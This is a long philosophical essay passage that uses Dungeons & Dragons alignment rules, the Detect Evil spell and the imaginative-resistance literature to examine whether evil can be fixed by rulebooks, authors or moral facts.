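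A group of players could try something similar by writing the rules about Evil before the campaign starts, without knowing which characters they will play. Any of them might get the paladin, the thief or the captive goblin. They would probably want some protection for captives and have little reason to let a creature's species decide whether others may kill it. On this view, fixing evil in advance means publishing the result of such a procedure. Neither the referee nor the publisher can change the result alone, but the group can correct it by showing that the procedure went wrong, perhaps because nobody had considered goblins who only cook and don't fight.

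The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why anyone should care what imaginary people, such as an ideal observer, would choose. An ideal observer might disapprove of stealing a newspaper, but drunken Vikings might cheer it and zealous samurai might think it dishonourable. Calling the observer's disapproval "wrongness" does not explain why a thief should listen to the observer rather than the Vikings.

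One reply is to replace the observer with an improved version of the person who has to act. The thief has some reason to care what he himself would think if he knew all the facts and had reflected on them properly. But his improved self and the paladin's may disagree, which would make morality relative to each person. Another reply suits a game better, because the players are real and have a reason to respect the rules they actually agreed on. But five players can also agree that it is acceptable to attack goblins, since goblins have no say in the agreement.

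The veil of ignorance is supposed to prevent this, since any player might turn out to be the goblin. But someone first has to decide that players should imagine themselves as goblins and need not imagine themselves as wolves or trees. That looks like a moral judgement about whose interests count. Constructivists can accept this and say that the procedure develops moral commitments people already have. Their theory would still be useful to a designer, but its definition of evil would depend on those commitments.

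### Keeping up a pretence

An error theorist has to decide what to do with moral language. Abolitionists would mostly give it up, but they could presumably still use it in plays and jokes, so an abolitionist could run a game full of Evil vampires. Moral fictionalists want to keep moral language in ordinary life too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019), they treat moral claims the way people treat "Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective", which people accept in some sense without believing it literally.

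Richard Joyce, the view's leading defender, thinks the pretence could be useful because people are bad at acting on their long-term interests. His example is a man who wants to get fit and tells himself that he *must* do fifty sit-ups. He knows that forty-nine would do, but if he allowed himself that thought while exercising, he would soon stop at thirty. Similarly, a person who thinks of cheating as simply wrong may resist a temptation that weighing costs and benefits would not help her resist.

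A moral fictionalist playing Dungeons & Dragons makes believe both that there is a vampire and that things can be evil. When the session ends, she stops pretending that there is a vampire but still pretends that things can be evil. For her, fixing evil in advance means agreeing on the content of the pretence, as children do when they decide that tree stumps are bears. The participants may change that content when another version would serve them better. A new version might produce better stories in a game or more trust between neighbours in ordinary life.

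One objection is that a pretence will fail when it is most needed. Someone who knows that "cheating is wrong" is make-believe will remember this when a lot of money is at stake. Joyce replies that people don't constantly think about everything they know. A person can admit in a philosophy seminar that nothing is wrong and never think of it at work, particularly if she formed the habit early. That may be true of small temptations, but it is less convincing for someone who must betray a friend to avoid a long prison sentence, because she will have plenty of time to think about whether her scruples are pretend.

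The objection matters much less in a game, because players have to keep up the pretence only for an evening, and what they lose by doing so is usually imaginary. A player whose paladin spares the goblin may lose a fight, but that loss is confined to the game. So fictionalism may be more plausible as an account of alignment than as an account of morality.

### Is every category arbitrary?

One objection to all these views is that they make the category of evil arbitrary. If no moral facts constrain the designer, she could apparently have classed torturers as Good and nurses as Evil.

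A choice can depend entirely on people and still have good reasons behind it. People invented the rules of chess, but a rule that White wins on the first move would still be a bad one, because the game would end before Black could play. Mackie thought the choice of standards was not objective but need not be arbitrary. A sheepdog trial that scored dogs on the length of their coats would not help a farmer find one that could herd sheep. A category that classed nurses as Evil would be just as unhelpful to players, who would have to ignore the word's ordinary meaning to follow the rules.

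Games also supply their own reasons. Reiland's *Constitutive Rules* describes Bernard Suits's view that the rules of a game permit only inefficient ways of doing things. For example, a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole. Killing the captive goblin would be the quickest way to deal with it, but the rule against Evil acts makes the paladin find another way, which is usually more interesting to play.

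Outside games, anti-realists do not think moral judgement is a matter of whim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no professional philosopher thinks morality is non-objective in the way that a favourite flavour of ice cream is. Most people's horror of torture is stable and connected to much else they care about, and they could not give it up at will.

These replies answer the complaint about nurses, but they don't show that a useful category is morally acceptable. Classing a whole people as Evil is useful to groups that want quick fights without guilt, so the old goblin entry was not arbitrary by the standard of usefulness.

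Suppose a group of players invents an Evil people closely modelled on real refugees. The players approve of the result, know all the relevant facts and apply the category consistently. An error theorist may loathe the game and refuse to join it, but she cannot say that the players have made a moral mistake. An expressivist can say that they have, and he condemns them by saying it. A constructivist can say that no fair procedure would have produced the category, though this will move the players only if they care about fairness. A realist can add that the players are wrong about an objective moral fact. Many people want to be able to say this, and it is probably the main claim that anti-realists have to give up or reinterpret.

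## Can an author or a rulebook make it true in a fiction that an act is evil?

Philosophers usually treat statements about fictional characters as shortened. "Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective" is false as a claim about the history of London, but "In the Holmes stories, Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective" is true, and Conan Doyle made it true by writing the stories. In the same way, a player can correctly say that a vampire in a game kills villagers for fun, even though the vampire does not exist. Authors can also make it true in a story that dragons exist or that people travel through time, but many philosophers think they cannot do this for moral verdicts. If so, a rulebook can establish that orcs exist in the game's world, but not whether killing them is right.

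### What makes something true in a story

The text alone does not determine what is true in a story. An unreliable narrator may say things that are false in the story, and every story leaves most things unsaid. Conan Doyle never mentions Holmes's liver, but Holmes surely has one.

David Lewis proposed in 1978 that a claim is true in a story if it would have been true had someone told the story as known fact. His analysis uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. "Holmes has a liver" is true in the Holmes stories if, among the worlds where someone tells those stories as known fact, some world where he has a liver is more like the actual world than any where he lacks one. Some world meets this condition because actual people have livers.

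This analysis can make what is true in a story depend on facts that no author or reader had in mind. In "The Speckled Band", Holmes works out that a snake climbed down a bell rope to kill its victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the species Conan Doyle probably meant cannot climb ropes, so on this analysis Holmes got the case wrong. Lewis therefore offered an alternative, which compares the story with what the author's community openly believed rather than with the actual world. This makes Holmes's solution correct, but it also makes it true in many Victorian novels that women are inferior to men, even in novels that never raise the subject.

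On either analysis, torturing a prisoner can be evil in a game even if no rulebook mentions it. If Lewis's original analysis is right and torture really is evil, that fact is part of the game's background, just as the fact that Holmes has a liver is part of the background of his stories. If the alternative is right, the background instead includes the moral opinions and prejudices of the author's community.

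Kendall Walton treats a novel as a prop in a game of make-believe, like the tree stumps that children treat as bears. He originally held that a claim is true in a novel if readers are supposed to imagine it, but later decided that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. The account suits Dungeons & Dragons, since the rulebook, the dice and the referee's notes all direct what the players should imagine. If the notes put a goblin in the next room, it is there in the fiction before any player has thought of it. Walton doubts that any single principle generates all the unstated truths. Genre conventions supply some of them, so a writer need not specify that the zombies in a story stumble rather than run.

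Authors can also write about impossible things. The philosopher Graham Priest wrote a story about a box that is both empty and not empty. Lewis thought nothing useful could be said about what is true in such blatantly impossible stories, but most writers on the subject disagree. A reader who reported that Priest's box was simply empty would have misunderstood the story.

### Giselda and Craig

In one story, a woman named Giselda kills her newborn baby, and the narrator says she "did the right thing; after all, it was a girl". Walton invented the line in 1994, and Tamar Gendler made it the standard example in an article of 2000. Readers accept that Giselda killed the baby because the author says so, but most do not accept that she was right. Gendler's own response was that the narrator thinks killing baby girls is acceptable and is wrong, even in the world of the story. She called this "doubling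 of the narrator", because the reader suddenly notices that the narrator is a person with opinions and not just a source of facts.

David Hume had noticed something similar in 1757. He could easily enjoy old poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring, but not poems that describe vicious conduct without any sign of blame. In 1994 Richard Moran named this phenomenon imaginative resistance. He imagined a version of *Macbeth* in which Duncan's murder happens just as it does in the play, but is unfortunate only because it spoils Macbeth's sleep.

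Brian Weatherson's example is a very short story in which Jack and Jill stand arguing in the fast lane of a motorway. A driver named Craig blames them for the traffic and shoots them both. The story ends with the claim that Craig did the right thing, because they should have argued somewhere out of the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* sets out four puzzles Weatherson found here: why it is not true in the story that Craig did the right thing, why readers find it hard to imagine that he did, why the last sentence feels so jarring, and why it makes the story worse as a piece of writing.

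The puzzle about truth in fiction matters most for a rulebook. It differs from the puzzle about imagining, because someone who reads a summary of *Oedipus* to pass an exam can accept everything in it as true in the play without imagining any of it.

A moral claim can also be false in a story even if some readers don't find it jarring. In *Poetic License*, Rosenbaum (2016) retells another of Weatherson's stories, about Smith, a man described as moral "in every respect", who holds a monthly feast of meat for his village. A reader who thinks eating meat is wrong will balk at the description. If that reader is right about meat, it is false in the story that Smith is moral in every respect, although meat eaters notice nothing odd. The same could be true of an old adventure in which the heroes are praised for wiping out a goblin camp. Its first players may have felt no resistance, but that would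 not show that the heroes did right, even in the story.

### Why the author's word fails

Walton's explanation is that readers cannot imagine what the author asks them to. An act is wrong because of its other features, such as being the deliberate killing of a child, and he suspects that we cannot fully understand what it would be for wrongness to depend on different features. An author can invent a society that approves of killing baby girls. Liao and Gendler write in *The Problem of Imaginative Resistance* that Walton doubts the society could be right in any possible story world, though he adds that he has "learned never to say never about such things".

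Gendler objected that readers can imagine impossible things. She wrote a story in which twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven, and thought that readers could imagine this by attending to different parts at different times. On her view, readers are unwilling rather than unable to imagine that Giselda was right. People pick up beliefs from fiction. For example, they may learn from a realistic novel about doctors how a thyroid disease affects the eyes. When they read that Giselda was right, they feel that the author is recommending this as a view of the actual world, and they decline to accept it.

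This explains why the line about Giselda feels like propaganda, but not why moral claims in particular should cause trouble. Gendler argued that a reader cannot assume the author is only pretending, because moral claims, if true at all, are true in every possible world, and because people disagree about them. Franzén, in *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance*, replies that the same holds for theories of what a person is. He believes that human beings are living bodies, but he easily accepts that in Dante's *Inferno* they are immaterial souls.

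Weatherson's *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* (2004) argues that the problem concerns "higher-level" claims and has little to do with morality as such. A higher-level claim is true only because more basic facts make it true. Whether something is a television, for instance, depends on what it is made of and what it does. An author can choose the basic facts of a story, but not which higher-level descriptions fit them. If the author fully describes an ordinary knife and then calls it a television, the story still doesn't contain a television. Similarly, once the author has told us what Craig did and why, nothing among those facts could make the shooting right.

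This seems to me the best explanation of why the author's say-so isn't enough in these cases, and it covers knives as well as murders. The *Inferno* is still a problem for it. A reader who thinks a living body makes someone a person has to accept a story in which something else does, and if Weatherson's principle is right, this should be as hard as accepting the knife.

Other philosophers think the problem lies in the examples. Kathleen Stock argued in 2005 that the line about Giselda makes no sense to readers because they lack a context for it. If every girl in Giselda's town faced a life of unspeakable slavery, readers might understand the claim and even accept it. Stock's critics object that she disregards a point Weatherson made in 2004, that such stories carry an unspoken "that's all". The author gave the baby's sex as the whole reason, so a reader who adds slavery has changed the story.

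Cain Todd goes further and denies that there is a special puzzle. He thinks it arises only with crude stories philosophers have written for the purpose, and that moral realists are especially prone to it because of their existing beliefs about morality. Real examples are scarce. In *Empirically investigating imaginative resistance*, the psychologist Jessica Black describes searching for hours for short published fiction that openly presents an immoral act as right, and finding only one passage explicit enough to use, from Haruki Murakami's novel *1Q84*. But this scarcity could also mean that novelists know such sentences do not work.

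Crooked Timber's *Morality Tales* (2011) disagrees with Walton, holding that the morality of fiction and the morality of its readers diverge "all the time". An example from Bradford Skow might seem to support this. In the children's novel *My Side of the Mountain*, a boy of fourteen runs away to live in a hollow tree. His father eventually finds him, is impressed, and goes home without him. Skow read the book without wondering whether the father was neglecting his son. He argues that readers resist a moral judgement only when the story makes them ask whether it is correct. That fits the novel well, but not noticing a judgement is different from accepting it, and a reader who later thinks about the father may decide that he was a bad parent all along.

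### What readers do when someone asks them

Most of this debate relied on philosophers' reports of their own reactions. Liao, Strohminger and Sripada (2014), in *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance*, tested whether other readers react the same way and whether a story's genre affects their reactions.

In their first study, students at the University of Michigan read a story in the style of a Greek myth. Hippolytos tricks Larisa into eating a magic leaf that binds her to him for ever. Her mother appeals to Zeus, who declares that the trick was just. The students rated, from 1 to 7, whether the trick was morally right in the world of the story. Those who personally disagreed with Zeus were less likely to accept that it was right in the story (a correlation of 0.50). A group of 33 students also rated their knowledge of Greek myths, and those who reported knowing more were more willing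 to accept this (0.52). The researchers suggest that these students were used to stories in which a god's command settles what is right.

The second study compared two stories with nearly the same plot, in which a religious leader announces that the youngest girl must die and her mother hands her over. One was a police drama set in Texas in 2010, where a preacher says the death will bring back the light. The other was an Aztec creation myth, where a high priest says it will renew the sun. Thirty people recruited online read both. They agreed about equally that each mother *believed* she was doing right, with average ratings of 5.60 for Texas and 5.93 for the myth. But their average ratings of whether she really did the right thing in the world of the story were 3.03 for Texas and 4.17 for the myth.

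So genre, or something that goes with it, affects what readers accept. But 4.17 is barely above the middle of the scale, and the sample was small. The two stories may also differ in their facts. A reader of the myth can suppose that the gods exist and that the sun will go out, whereas a reader of the police drama will probably take the preacher to be deluded. A reader who thinks it right to sacrifice one child to save everyone, but wrong to do it for nothing, could then give different answers about the two stories while holding the same moral principles. The researchers also point out that neither study used a story that states the immoral claim outright, as the stories about Giselda and Craig do.

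In *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*, Kim, Kneer and Stuart asked whether readers resist value judgements more than other strange claims. They analysed responses from 845 people, each of whom read one of 24 short texts. Half the texts made an odd evaluative claim, about morality, humour or beauty, and half made an odd factual one. In the text about beauty, a student of Picasso has painted a whole canvas the yellow of the McDonald's arches, and different versions call it anything from "somewhat beautiful" to one of the most beautiful works ever made. Participants rated how far they disagreed that the claim would be true in a work of fiction, and how hard it was to imagine. They also rated how unusual and surprising it was and how different a world would be if it were true, and the researchers combined these ratings into a "weirdness" score.

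Difficulty in imagining a claim depended mostly on how weird it was, and once the researchers allowed for that, it made little difference whether the claim was evaluative. This made much more difference to whether people accepted the claim as true in the fiction. On a scale where 7 meant complete disagreement, people gave evaluative claims an average of 4.48 and factual ones 2.89, and the gap remained when the claims were equally weird. This is good evidence for treating Weatherson's puzzles as separate. It also suggests that authors have less control over values in general than over facts, not only over moral values, although a single moral text is weak evidence. The average for evaluative claims was close to the middle of the scale, so these readers were reluctant to accept them but did not firmly reject them.

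Readers also differ a good deal in how strongly they resist immoral fictional worlds. Black and Barnes's *Measuring the unimaginable* (2017) introduced the Imaginative Resistance Scale, a questionnaire on which people report this resistance. People who are easily disgusted scored higher, and in several later samples Black found an even stronger link with concern about moral purity. She also found that people are less willing than able to imagine immoral scenarios, but about equally willing and able to imagine fantasy worlds. That supports Gendler's view that resistance is partly a refusal to imagine. But people rated Gendler's story about twelve as at least as hard to imagine as Giselda's being right, so it is a poor example of an impossibility that readers accept easily.

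*Emotion in imaginative resistance* reports later experiments that test the author's power more directly. In the first study, which had 176 participants, people resisted the idea that harmful acts could be morally acceptable in the world of a story, whatever its author claimed.

### Could another world have a different morality?

Most moral philosophers think that basic moral truths are necessary, meaning that they hold in every possible world, which is why it was hard for Harrow and Senn to have different moral rules. If they are right, and Lewis's analysis is too, the author cannot make the last line of Giselda's story true in the story, because there is no possible world in which someone tells the whole story, including that line, as known fact.

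The account is too simple, because authors can make impossible things true in their stories. If Priest's story can contain a box that is both empty and not empty, a realist needs to explain why Walton's cannot contain a Giselda who was right. Weatherson's principle could explain this, since it concerns how descriptions fit the facts in a story and does not depend on stories being possible. The necessity of moral truths would then explain very little.

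A minority of philosophers, including Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen, think basic moral principles could have been different, much as the laws of physics could have been. On their view, there is a possible world in which Giselda does what she does in the story, for the same reason, and is right. An author could presumably set a story there, just as science-fiction writers set stories in worlds where ships travel faster than light. A game designer could also stipulate in a rulebook that the strong may do as they like with the weak, and this would be a fact about the game's world rather than an opinion held by its tyrants.

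It is then puzzling that readers accept new physics so much more readily than new ethics. But a defender of contingency can say that people hold their moral beliefs more firmly. Peter Kung argues that the limits on what we can imagine come either from what we already believe or from what we are willing to entertain, so they are a poor guide to what is impossible. This seems right, and it makes imaginative resistance weak evidence on either side. An experiment by Reinecke and Horne (2018), which Franzén mentions, calls for the same caution. Participants were more ready to accept that God could change the law of non-contradiction than that God could change fundamental moral laws, but few philosophers would conclude that morality is more necessary than logic.

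The finding is still useful to a designer whose world has gods, because players may accept that a god can make a square circle but doubt that the same god can make cruelty good.

### Taking one's feelings into the story

Anti-realists can also explain why an author's say-so does not make an act evil in a fiction. Franzén offers an explanation for anyone who thinks that evaluations depend on people's attitudes, including subjectivists, relativists and expressivists. Following Hume, he says that readers set aside many of their beliefs when they enter a story but keep their feelings. Readers accept hobbits in a novel even though they know there are none, but a reader who loves sunsets does not stop loving them because a novelist calls one ugly, as long as the sunset in the story looks like a real one.

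Franzén puts this in terms borrowed from theories of taste. Whether "saltimbocca is tasty" is true depends on two things, what the dish is like and whose taste is in question. Likewise, "Craig did the right thing" is true or false relative to a world *w* and a sensibility *s*, which is a complete set of evaluative responses. The phrase "in the story" changes the world and leaves the sensibility alone:

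"In the story, *p*" is true at (*w*, *s*) if and only if *p* is true at (*w*′, *s*) for every world *w*′ that fits the story.

When *p* is "Craig shot Jack and Jill", its truth depends only on the world, and Craig shot them in every world that fits the story. When *p* is "Craig did the right thing", the reader judges those same worlds by her own sensibility, and by that standard Craig didn't do the right thing in any of them. She can also read the sentence as reporting someone else's sensibility, just as a person watching a cat eat might say the cat food is really tasty, meaning that the cat likes it. On that reading, the line about Giselda reports what the narrator thinks, which was Gendler's response.

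This kind of relativist predicts that readers with different attitudes will correctly find different moral truths in the same story. Franzén's example is a novel about Nelson Mandela which states that the struggle against apartheid was wicked. Most of us would reject this as false even in the novel, but a committed racist would accept it. A realist who follows Weatherson would say that the racist is mistaken about both the novel and South Africa. An expressivist can say so too, because to call the racist mistaken is to express one's own opposition to apartheid.

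Gangster films are harder for the theory to explain. Audiences cheer for people they would report to the police in real life, so they seem not to bring all their feelings to the film. Franzén accepts that a story can change how we feel, but he thinks it then changes how we feel about the actual world too. I doubt many people leave *Goodfellas* with a higher opinion of the Mafia. Perhaps viewers enjoy the gangsters without judging that they did right. That would be consistent with the theory, but it would also mean that cheering for a character is a poor sign of what a viewer takes to be true in the film.

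Error theorists may have to allow authors the most freedom. Just as an atheist can accept that God exists in the *Inferno*, an error theorist can accept that things are right and wrong in a story, though nothing is in reality. If moral facts are absent from our world but could exist in an invented one, there seems to be no reason the author can't decide what they are. An error theorist could still expect readers to object, because readers are used to applying the moral standards they grew up with.

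### Several authors at one table

A novelist finishes the book before anyone reads it, but the referee and players in Dungeons & Dragons make up the story as they play. The publisher describes the orcs, the referee places some of them in a cave and may change the description, and the players decide what their characters do there. Each of them can make some things true in the fiction without asking the others. A player can make her paladin lower her sword by saying so, and the referee can make an orc run away in the same way. On Walton's account, these things become true in the fiction because everyone at the table is now supposed to imagine them.

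This arrangement does not obviously give anyone authority over moral verdicts. Suppose the referee announces that the party did the right thing by killing an infant orc. Players who disagree can object to the referee directly, whereas a novel's readers can only complain or stop reading. The referee might then withdraw the verdict, or explain that it was the village priest's opinion. If the referee insists on it, the players have the same reason to reject it as Giselda's readers have.

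Compare two sentences that a rulebook might contain: "Orcs carry an Evil aura" and "Killing orc infants is right".

A rulebook can easily make it true that orcs carry an Evil aura. The aura is an invented property, the rules define what it does, and nothing else the players know about orcs conflicts with it. Accepting it takes no more effort than accepting a ring that makes its wearer invisible, and a realist, a relativist and an error theorist can all do so without giving up anything they believe about morality. (Whether the aura gives anyone a reason to attack an orc is a separate question.)

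Players already know that infants are helpless and have harmed nobody. If a rulebook doesn't change those facts but states that killing orc infants is right, then on Weatherson's view nothing makes that verdict true in the fiction, just as nothing makes the last line of the story about Craig true. Mentioning the aura does not help unless the aura is a sign of something that would matter morally in its own right.

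The older rulebooks mostly made a claim that falls between these two, that orcs have an inborn tendency to cruelty. An author can make this true in a fiction, because how a creature tends to behave is a fact about its psychology, and authors may invent any psychology they please. *An error concerning noses* considers a similar case, a story in which the shape of people's noses correlates with their character, and notes that Weatherson's diagnosis would not apply to it. It would not apply to orcs either. Many people find the claim about orcs offensive, but their objection is to writing or enjoying such a story and does not show that the claim is false in the game.

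A referee who wants the killing to be right can change the facts. For example, the creature in the cradle could be a demon in disguise that will slaughter the village at dawn unless the players kill it. The players may then agree that they should kill it, because given these facts the killing is right by their own moral views. Stock did the same for Giselda when she imagined a town where all girls become slaves. Weatherson's "that's all" has less force in a game, since the story is still in progress and anyone can ask the referee for more information. But the referee has then justified killing a disguised demon, not the orc infants that the rulebook's sentence was about.

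Genre might offer another way. Some groups treat the game as a series of raids in which goblins are just obstacles, much as the coyote's falls in a *Road Runner* cartoon are just gags. Skow's account suggests that such a group can kill goblins for years without anyone objecting because nobody has a reason to ask whether the killing is right. When the referee describes a cradle, the players have a reason to ask, and the mood changes. If Liao and his colleagues are correct that genre helps to determine what is true in a story, the group may even be entitled to say that killing a goblin isn't wrong in this sort of game.

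That works only if everyone is playing in the same genre. One player may think the game is a cartoon while another thinks it is a war story, and the experiments suggest that people would differ in how much they resist even if they agreed about the genre. Giving each player a share in the authorship may not settle the matter either. Black asked people to write their own description of a world in which Giselda was right. They wrote more than they did for two scenarios unrelated to morality, and were more likely to say afterwards that they had failed.

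A rulebook can still define killing orc infants as not an Evil act. Like the rule for checkmate, this is true because it is in the rules, and a paladin who killed an orc infant would keep her powers. Her player could accept the ruling and still think that, in the story, the paladin had done something evil.

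## If a spell can detect Evil, does anyone have a reason to oppose what it detects?

Before the adventurers decide what to do with the captive goblin, their cleric, a priest who can cast spells, could check whether it is Evil. The third-edition rules include a spell for this, *Detect Evil*, which the goblin cannot resist. The thief expects a positive result to end the argument. It would show that the goblin has the property the rules define as Evil, but he would still need to show that this property gives someone a reason to kill it. Similarly, even if evil is an objective property, moral realists have to explain why anyone should oppose the things that have it.

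### What the spell measures

The spell covers a sixty-foot cone, and the cleric learns more the longer she concentrates. After one round, about six seconds of game time, she knows whether there is any Evil in the area. After two, she knows how many Evil auras there are and how strong the strongest is. After three, she knows the strength and direction of each aura, and its exact location if it is in her line of sight. A thin sheet of lead blocks the spell.

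An aura's strength depends on the kind and power of its source. Most creatures' power is measured in Hit Dice, the number of dice that determine how much damage they can take. An "outsider" is a being from another plane, such as a devil.

| Source of the aura | Faint | Moderate | Strong | Overwhelming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil creature (Hit Dice) | 10 or fewer | 11–25 | 26–50 | 51 or more |
| Undead (Hit Dice) | 2 or fewer | 3–8 | 9–20 | 21 or more |
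| Evil outsider (Hit Dice) | 1 or fewer | 2–4 | 5–10 | 11 or more |
| Cleric of an evil god (level) | 1 | 2–4 | 5–10 | 11 or more |
| Evil magic item or spell (caster level) | 2 or lower | 3–8 | 9–20 | 21 or higher |

The spell's table gives an Evil creature with 10 Hit Dice a faint aura, a 10th-level cleric of an evil god a strong one, and an Evil outsider with 11 Hit Dice an overwhelming one. The strength of the aura does not depend on what the creature has done. An Evil innkeeper with one Hit Die who has poisoned forty guests has a faint aura, and so does an Evil ogre that has only stolen sheep. If the innkeeper gave up poisoning and rose to 5th level as a cleric of an evil god, the aura would become strong.

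Some entries do not require the source to be Evil. The row for undead omits the word, and the row for clerics depends on the god's alignment rather than the cleric's. Clerics only have to stay close to their god's alignment, so a neutral priest of an evil god would apparently register. An enchanted dagger can also register, although it has no intentions, and the place where a powerful demon died can keep a dim aura for up to six days. Tigers, traps and poisons do not register, so the spell is not a general test for danger either.

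The fifth-edition spell *Detect Evil and Good* reveals any aberration, celestial, elemental, fey, fiend or undead within thirty feet, and any magically consecrated or desecrated place or object nearby. It does not respond to alignment, so it detects an angel but not a human murderer. Under the 2014 rules it does not detect goblins, because they are humanoids. The newest rules class goblins as fey, so the spell now detects them, although the standard goblin warrior is no longer Evil.

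### The Evil Quotient

The thief's argument depends on the older spell. In an online discussion of the game, one player described a lawful neutral character who turned on his own party when they attacked some goblins, because the goblins were innocent until proven guilty. Another participant calculated the chance that all the goblins in a group of five deserved to hang. If each goblin has a 95 percent chance of being Evil, and 80 percent of Evil creatures have committed a hanging offence, the chance is (0.95 × 0.8)⁵, or about 25 percent. The participant admitted that the goblins in an adventure are not a random sample.

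A successful *Detect Evil* on each goblin would raise the 95 percent to near certainty, but the chance that all five were guilty would rise only to 0.8⁵, about 33 percent. The larger uncertainty is about what the goblins have done, which the spell does not reveal.

Someone else thought that in a world where people can see who is Evil, an Evil creature's life might have negative value even if the creature has committed no crime. The best reply in the discussion renamed the property. The caster senses a quantity for each target, which she could call the target's Evil Quotient, or EQ. She may know from experience that creatures with a high EQ tend to make others worse off. She still needs to know whether a high EQ causes this harm or is only correlated with it, and whether the welfare of high-EQ creatures should count for less than anyone else's.

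The new name changes nothing about the spell, so if killing a creature for its high EQ sounds less reasonable than killing it for being Evil, part of the apparent justification came from the word "Evil". A defender of the label replied that people in the game world know much more than a number, including that Evil creatures go to different afterlives and that different spells affect them. These facts make EQ an important property in that world, but they don't show that high-EQ creatures matter less.

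Another participant imagined Jim, a criminal who has served his sentence and is trying to reform. He constantly feels evil impulses and still registers as Evil, but he will resist the impulses for the next two weeks and then stop registering. The party wants to kill him for his belongings. The defender of the label answered that resisting the impulses is a Good act, and that the authorities should arrest Jim anyway because Evil people will commit Evil acts. But Jim commits none in the example, so the spell's result would at most justify watching him, not killing him.

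The discussion also produced a definition that might connect Evil to reasons more directly. It gives each being a number between −1 and 1 for how far its aims depend on the welfare of others. The number is positive for a Good being, which wants others to do well as part of what it wants for itself, and negative for an Evil being, which wants them to do badly. The definition's proposer thought it explained why paladins slay Evil creatures. A paladin who wants everyone to do well has to include creatures whose welfare depends on everyone else's misery. The proposer thought this would set off an endless oscillation, which the paladin could stop only by killing those creatures.

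That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a paladin and a devil would each have a welfare of 10 if they ignored each other, and that their numbers are 0.5 and −0.5:

*paladin* = 10 + 0.5 × *devil*

*devil* = 10 − 0.5 × *paladin*

Both equations hold when the paladin's welfare is 12 and the devil's is 4. A gain for the paladin upsets the devil, which upsets the paladin in turn, but each effect is half the size of the one before, so the oscillation dies out. If she killed the devil, her welfare would fall to 10, because she cares about it. She would have a reason to kill it only if its conduct did enough harm to her or to others.

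Other participants complained that the definition did not fit the game. It would make Evil creatures rare and hard to play, since most villains are selfish rather than sadistic, taking what they want with little concern for who loses by it. Mindless undead are a worse problem, because the rules class some of them as Evil although they have no aims. One player suggested that the spell detects both wickedness and the negative energy that animates corpses. Another proposed an experiment in which a good or neutral cleric raises a corpse and someone then casts *Detect Evil*. If the spell responds to two different things, a positive reading is even less help in deciding whom to fight.

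### From a property to a reason

All these proposals describe what the property is, but for it to bear on what the thief should do, it must also have authority, which is the power to give someone a real reason to act beyond the fact that it classifies the act. For example, moving a pawn three squares breaks the rules of chess, and driving drunk violates moral standards, but people who don't care about chess can ignore its rules, and they can't ignore the case against drunk driving in the same way.

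*Explaining Practical Normativity* illustrates this authority with conflicts between standards. For a guest at a speech, interrupting to warn people about a fire is rude but obligatory. A guest who politely keeps quiet has done the wrong thing, and not just by one of two standards. The moral "ought" is supposed to settle such conflicts, but evil in the rulebook does not obviously do this. It determines which spells hurt a creature, and a character can know all about it and still ask what to do. Neutral characters in the third edition, for example, accept that good and evil are objective but aim for a balance between them.

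A realist may say that real evil, unlike Evil in the rulebook, has authority built into it. Mackie thought this authority was what made objective values so strange, but Shamik Dasgupta has an objection that would apply even if they weren't strange. Hayward (2019), in *Immoral realism*, quotes him as telling realists not to call any feature of the world goodness "unless you've already shown that you have something we should promote". Dasgupta compares a realist who does this to someone who claims that water is mercury. Water is clear and boils at 100°C, while mercury is silvery and boils at about 357°C, so this person has to explain the mismatch. In the same way, someone who discovers a new property of acts cannot give it authority by naming it "goodness".

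A realist can reply that no further argument is needed, because anyone who understood what goodness was would see that people ought to promote it. This is a reasonable claim about goodness, but Dasgupta asks how the realist knows that the property she has posited *is* goodness. To know that, she would have to start from what people should promote and work back to the property.

Naturalists face the same question, although some of them think the demand for authority is unclear. If "authority" means only that people usually take a standard seriously, many natural properties could have it, but if it means something no natural property could have, the demand assumes that naturalism is false. Non-cognitivists don't need to look for authority in the property, because they can explain the special force of "ought" by the psychology of the people who use the word. On their view, a spell could detect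 everything detectable about a goblin without settling whether to condemn it.

### Moral facts in the wrong places

Matthew Bedke tests whether moral judgements are about a special property by asking what people would do if they learned that the property was missing or was somewhere unexpected. According to his 2014 paper *A Menagerie of Duties?*, people tend not to give up their moral judgements when they accept evidence that there are no non-natural properties, and tend not to form new ones when they accept evidence of such a property. He concludes that moral judgements are not beliefs about non-natural properties, though they may be beliefs of some other sort and such properties may exist.

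Suppose a wizard perfects a version of *Detect Evil* that responds to the property non-naturalists identify with evil. It gives no reading for a man who tortures babies, but a strong one for a nurse. If being evil consists in having this property, the party should presumably stop opposing the torturer and start opposing the nurse. Bedke thinks it would be immoral for non-naturalists to change their minds about torture because of such evidence, but irrational to ignore it if torture's wrongness really depends on the property.

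One reply is that the evidence is ambiguous. In a puzzle from this debate, an oracle rolls a hundred-sided die. If it lands on any number from 1 to 99, she will use the letter F to mean "bad", and if it lands on 100, she will use it to mean something else. Suppose she then announces that a list of things are F, and all of them are acts of kindness. Before hearing the list, someone might have thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that these acts were bad, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that the oracle would list them if F meant something else. That person should now be about 99 percent confident that F does not mean "bad".

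The same applies to the wizard's claim about the new spell. When the spell singles out the nurse, we naturally conclude that it detects something other than evil. Ambiguous testimony of this kind is a problem for everyone, whatever they think about moral facts, and not just for non-naturalists. But anyone who reasons this way is using her moral judgement to test the spell, so she cannot also base that judgement on the spell.

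Realists can also believe that moral questions have objective answers while denying that people should rely on such a device to get them. Even if a telegraph truthfully answered every moral question, it might be wrong to act on its answers without thinking about the matter for oneself. If that were wrong, the telegraph would say so if asked.

### Is it immoral to be a realist?

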